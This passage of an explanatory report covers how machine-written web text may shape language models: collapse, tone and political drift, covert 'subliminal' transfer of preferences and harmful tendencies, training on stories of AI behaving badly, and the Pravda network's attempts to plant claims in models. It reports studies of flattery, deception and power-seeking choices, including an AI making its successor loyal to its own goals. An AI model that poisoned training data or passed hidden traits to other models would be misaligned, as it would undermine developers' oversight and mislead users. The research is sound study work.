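Machine text can make a model less likely to learn rare facts, even if that text is accurate and the human-written pages containing those facts remain available. Suppose four human-written pages explain how to repair an obscure kettle, and a builder trains on a random half of all available pages. The chance of missing all four is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. Now suppose machine-written pages that don't mention the kettle triple the total, and the builder still trains on the same number of pages. Each page then has a one in six chance of selection, and the chance of missing all four rises to (5/6)⁴, or about 48%.

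A builder can avoid this by training on more pages or by filtering out repetitive ones. The greater risk is to knowledge that has appeared since 2022, because no earlier snapshot contains it. If local news sites and specialist forums publish less or block crawlers, some of that knowledge may never reach a public dataset.

Average scores can hide such losses. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes research in which language models stayed fluent while their grasp of facts got worse, and theoretical work in which synthetic data cut off the rare end of a distribution instead of thinning it evenly. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites experiments in which vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning all became less varied over successive generations. These experiments used a much higher share of machine text than the web contains, so they are a better guide to the kinds of loss to look for in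 larger models than to the size of those losses.

### Whether any deployed model has collapsed

No good public evidence shows that machine text from the web has caused collapse in a deployed model. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, calls the evidence on recent models "mixed" and notes that companies mostly haven't disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model has avoided collapse because web text does little harm or because its developer removed most of the machine text.

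Post-training can make a model's answers more alike even if all its pretraining data was human-written, so bland or repetitive writing from a chatbot isn't enough to show that training on machine text caused the problem. New models also usually differ from their predecessors in size, data and training method, so a change in their factual knowledge could have many causes.

Changes in the training text are at best indirect evidence that models are getting worse. To estimate when collapse might begin, Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, measured how similar English Wikipedia articles in Common Crawl were to one another from 2013 to 2025. Similarity rose steadily, but the rise started years before ChatGPT. They suspect earlier neural networks used for translation were responsible. They did not train models on the articles, so the trend can't show that any model got worse.

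Hugging Face ran the closest thing to a direct test, comparing models each trained on a single Common Crawl snapshot. It found no drastic harm, but the snapshots end in early 2024 and the tests weren't designed to detect a loss of rare facts.

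## What values and habits machine text passes on

A model can avoid collapse and stay fluent and accurate, yet still pick up the tone or opinions of the text it trained on. Researchers can't observe a model's values directly, so they measure its tone, its political slant, whose lives and views it represents well, and how it behaves in tests. In experiments, researchers have changed the last three by changing the training text. No one has yet traced such a change in a deployed model to machine text from the web.

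### Machine-written pages are more cheerful

Dolezal and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on their samples of new websites. Machine-written and machine-assisted sites had an average positive score of 0.70, 107% higher than the 0.34 for other sites. If machine text made up 14% of a dataset and both kinds of text scored as they did in these samples, the dataset's average would be about 0.39, compared with 0.34 without machine text.

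Part of the gap may come from the pages' purpose. Machine text is more common on commercial sites, and a shop's product page is usually cheerful whether a person or a machine wrote it. Dolezal and colleagues didn't compare sites of the same kind. They also used a classifier trained on tweets and ran it on only the first 500 characters of each page.

They then used 33 monthly samples to check whether pages changed as the machine share rose. The machine share correlated with positive sentiment (0.56) and similarity in meaning (0.47). Its correlations with factual errors (−0.19) and similarity of style (0.24) were not statistically significant.

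With only 33 data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to count as significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The two significant results are also open to doubt, because the machine share rose throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025.

The finding on accuracy is especially weak. Fifty people each checked up to five claims from each of five articles, which gives at most 1,250 claims, or 38 a month. Suppose 5% of claims on human sites and 10% on machine sites were wrong. As the machine share rose from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75%. But the error rate in a sample of 38 claims would typically vary by three or four points by chance. The study could therefore fail to detect an error rate in machine text twice that of human text.

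A simulation with Danish news avoids comparing different kinds of page. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, had three language models rewrite articles from 2022 and replaced some of the originals with the rewrites. The rewrites had fewer names and numbers than the originals and a more emotionally charged tone. They also left out more facts than they added.

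Machine rewrites made coverage of an event more varied when outlets had relied on the same news agency. When coverage already differed, rewriting one article at a time made it more alike, but merging several articles made it more varied. Machine rewriting can add variety in wording while removing facts.

### When ranking works like a reward

Developers deliberately reward a model for answers that people prefer. The web could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, if people's choices determine which machine text reaches the next model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens in an idealised version of this loop. A model produces several outputs, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Each output has a reward, a number that measures how much users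 like it, and the chance of picking it is proportional to exp(reward). If users choose among a very large number of outputs, then:

new probability of a text = old probability × exp(reward) / (average of exp(reward) over all the model's texts)

Suppose half of a model's articles are cheerful and half are neutral, and users are twice as likely to pick a cheerful one. The odds in favour of cheerful articles double each round, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, so their share rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. If users choose between only two articles at a time, the share rises more slowly, to 58%, 66% and 74%, because the two are often both cheerful or both neutral.

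Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated selection has the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard post-training method. That method penalizes the model for moving away from the original model. In repeated selection, the equivalent penalty weakens each round, and without fresh data only the highest-reward texts remain.

A steady supply of human text limits the drift but doesn't remove it. In the example with many options, suppose human articles stay evenly split between cheerful and neutral:

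| Human text in each round's training data | Cheerful share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 75% | 55% |

A preference can have side effects. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly trained a generator of small images on its own output, favouring pictures that a classifier could identify with confidence. Some categories became much more common than others because the classifier was more confident about them, even though the selection rule wasn't based on category. When two-thirds of the training weight went to real photographs, the categories stayed roughly equally common.

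Human text is a weaker safeguard if readers' tastes change or someone manipulates which text gets chosen. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to users whose preferences shift along with the model, and lists drifting preferences and loss of variety among the risks. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data failed to correct for manipulated choices. A publisher who buys links to raise a page's rank manipulates selection in a similar way.

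On the web, the reward also depends on who is choosing and what they can see. A person who picks one of four images has seen all four, but someone choosing a search result sees only a title and a short extract, so clicks reward pages for what readers expect to find in them. Advertising income depends on how many ads people see, which favours long slideshows like AutoBait's over short answers. A publisher who keeps the prompts that earn the most will therefore produce text with more suspense and less information.

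Dataset builders then select text by their own criteria, which can reverse the effect of clicks. For example, if clicks double the odds that a page is a shocking slideshow, but a quality classifier passes slideshows a quarter as often as other pages, the combined effect is to halve those odds. Models therefore don't necessarily learn from the most profitable text.

Nobody has estimated the combined reward for web text. Ferbach and colleagues also assume that each model learns from a selection of the previous model's outputs, but the web mixes text from many models and people.

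### Political slant over repeated training

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether repeated training strengthens a political slant. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model wrote its own version of each article by continuing the original in blocks of 64 tokens, and the next model was trained on those versions. They used a classifier to measure the slant of the output.

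| Model | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| After fine-tuning on the balanced real articles | 53.7% |
| Sixth generation, machine text only | 67.6% |
| Tenth generation, with 10% of the real articles added each round | 41.9% |
| Tenth generation, with all earlier data kept | 42.7% |

In the machine-only rounds, the centrist share stayed at about 35%, while left-leaning articles had almost disappeared by the sixth generation. Adding real articles prevented this, probably because those articles were balanced. When Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles, the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though they added real articles each round. Adding human text moves a model towards whatever slant that text has, balanced or not.

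The 88.2% figure, from the rounds that included real articles, is better evidence than the 67.6% figure from the machine-only rounds. The machine-only text broke down into repeated and disconnected sentences, which a classifier trained on ordinary news may misclassify. With real articles added, the text stayed readable and the slant still grew. In both cases the models always generated the most likely next word, which may exaggerate the drift.

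In a broader set of tests, such growth was unusual. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave a model a persona or belief and trained a series of models on one another's output. In ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually faded or stayed the same, and in the rare cases it grew, the writing generally became less coherent. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, and this growth disappeared when each round began with a fresh copy. Developers usually pretrain a new model from scratch, so such build-up is less likely to happen through the web.

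GPT-2's drift to the right is weak evidence of which way current models would drift, if they drift at all. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to a German voting quiz with the parties' positions and found that larger models leaned more to the left. Post-training may add a slant too. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 news articles and found consistent political bias in the models trained to follow instructions, but not in those that had only been pretrained. Publishers mostly use models that follow instructions, so a slant from one company's post-training could end up in another company's pretraining data, though no study has traced this.

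Repeated training can also affect how well a model represents different people. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* describes a test of how often models recognise people's professions from short biographies, and reports the gap between the results for women and men. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 points when models trained repeatedly on human text. It generally widened when they trained on synthetic text, and was between 14 and 20 points depending on the method. It widened before scores on a general knowledge test fell noticeably, so a developer who checked only those scores could miss the change.

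### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any list that contained words. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed through lists of numbers.

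The effect probably depends on the two models' shared starting point. Training a student to imitate the teacher's lists adjusts the same internal numbers that produce its other answers. If both models began with identical internal numbers, an adjustment that makes their lists more alike also tends to make their other behaviour more alike. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough step of this kind can't move the student away from the teacher.

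Gisler and colleagues used text more like what publishers produce. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded any version that changed the meaning. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the reworded sentences. Its preference was 19 points higher for dolphins and 11 points higher for eagles than that of a copy trained on a neutral model's rewordings. The effect was only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls.

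The preference for dolphins spread almost as strongly, by 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. An editor checking every fact or a filter looking for praise of dolphins would have found nothing to remove.

The effect is less likely in pretraining on web text than in these experiments. The student made ten training passes over text from a single teacher that was a copy of itself. A new model starts pretraining with random weights and trains on text by many people and models.

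The training method may matter as well. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested open models using different training methods. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by leaving a model's original numbers unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Student models picked up the preference under some LoRA settings, but not when the researchers trained the whole model, as developers do in pretraining. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it saw the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13% without that instruction, compared with 9% for the original model.

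Some traits pass between different models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), harmful behaviour spread most when the training data came from a model in the teacher's family, but a good deal still spread when it came from a different model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers only selected from existing data. They kept pairs of answers in which a model's preference for the better answer grew when they instructed it to flatter users or behave badly. Different models trained on those pairs picked up the flattery or bad behaviour. Any rule for choosing training text, including a quality classifier, could in principle pass on a trait this way, but the experiment tested only selection designed to do so.

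A hidden preference seems to fade slowly over several generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then passed the preference through ten generations by training a fresh copy of the original model on number lists from the previous generation. The first model mentioned owls every time it was asked to choose an animal, the next in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers selected two of their three starting models because most of those models' lists passed the filter, so the preference might typically fade faster.

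When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instruction used in training, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still showed traces of a preference for them. Tests of a model's answers can therefore miss a trait. They also can't always predict how much of it the model will pass on. In some experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), teacher models with similar preferences passed on very different amounts, depending on how their training documents had expressed the preference.

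### Pretraining on stories about AI

The best evidence that pretraining text can shape behaviour comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI behaved well in one model's added documents and badly in the other's.

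The models then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do, such as whether it would make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or its own. Each question had one acceptable and one harmful option. The researchers had written the added documents to match some of the questions and kept the rest as a check.

| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
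|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to new questions, while the effect of stories about badly behaved AI was small and did not carry over. Removing discussion of AI helped, but less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that training data needs to show an AI considering a harmful option and rejecting it.

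The results show that people's writing about AI can influence a model too. The researchers took most of their ordinary data from DCLM, which dates from before 2023, so the discussion they removed was mostly written by people. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers replaced these with repeats of other documents, so part of that difference could have other causes.

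The test's training text was much more concentrated than anything the web is likely to produce by accident. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents showing good behavior for each matched question, and a content farm's articles about kettles contain nothing comparable. The models were also far smaller than the best current ones, and they only had to choose between two written options, which is easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost.

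### Whether post-training overrides the web

Post-training might make these differences irrelevant. Dolezal and colleagues think machine text on the web will probably not affect this stage, because developers mostly use newly generated data for it.

Tice and colleagues tested the objection by giving all four models the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The benefit of training on stories about well-behaved AI remained afterward. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful option for 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on those stories.

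In the main experiment, the harm from the bad stories did not last through post-training. Afterwards, the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a clear concept of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. In further tests, they found ways of adding the stories that caused a lasting increase in harmful choices.

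Even so, the experiment probably understates what post-training can do. Its safety examples mainly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, but its questions were about deception and power-seeking. It also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. A company that targets the behaviour it cares about might remove most of what pretraining taught. Habits that nobody tests for, such as a slightly more cheerful tone or a narrower choice of examples, seem more likely to remain.

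Machine text could also improve the next model's behaviour, since it usually comes from chatbots trained to be polite and avoid harm. Language models wrote the stories of well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues successfully used to improve a model's behaviour. But the same group of models also wrote stories of badly behaved AI on request. What a model learns from machine text depends largely on what the publisher asked for, and most publishers ask for articles that attract customers or sell ads. An article about kettles, for example, may be polite but contains few examples of an AI refusing to do harm.

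### The Pravda network

Some publishers may want to influence models directly. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that mostly republish and translate material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but its sites have few human readers. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested the network might be targeting language models instead, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

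In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about 33% of their answers. It tested 15 claims, each with a neutral question, a leading question and a request of the kind a propagandist might make. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to articles on the network's sites.

Alyukov and colleagues disputed the explanation in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that August. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots used these sites for lack of other sources, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

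The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to spread, and two of its three kinds of question encouraged a false answer. Its 33% estimates how often chatbots fail on those subjects when questioned this way, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary users see the network's claims. Both explanations can also be true, because a propagandist can deliberately fill a gap in reliable coverage.

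Neither audit shows that the articles changed a model through training. When a chatbot links to a page, it has usually retrieved that page while answering, and the company can fix this the same day by blocking the site, without changing the model. A model that learned a claim in training can repeat it with web search switched off, even if the site is blocked. Asking the same questions with search on and off would help separate the two cases. Even a false answer without search wouldn't prove that Pravda was the source, since Russian state media had often published the same claim.

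A rough calculation suggests that the network could hardly change a model's general outlook through volume alone. At 500 tokens each, 3.6 million articles would contain 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of a dataset the size of FineWeb, even if every article passed the filters. Tice and colleagues' added stories, by comparison, made up 1%. But a few hundred articles could make up most of a model's training data on a specific claim if almost no one else has written about it.

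### From advertising money to a model's values

The links between web incentives and a model's values have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Advertising income affects what machine-written pages say | Shown in individual cases, such as AutoBait's prompts; inferred for the web as a whole |
| Machine-written pages have a different tone | Shown, but the type of page may explain part of the difference |
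| Ranking acts as a reward over successive models | Proved for a simplified loop and shown with small image generators; inferred for web text |
| Pretraining text changes how a model behaves | Shown with stories about AI that researchers added on purpose |
| The change survives post-training | Shown for good behaviour in small models; mixed for bad behaviour |
| Web incentives have changed a deployed model's values | Inferred |

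Researchers tested these links separately and with different kinds of text, so evidence for two neighbouring links doesn't show that an effect passes through both. For instance, machine-written pages are more cheerful than human-written ones, and stories about AI can change a model's choices in a test. But nobody has tested whether thousands of cheerful articles about products such as kettles make a model more likely to flatter its users.
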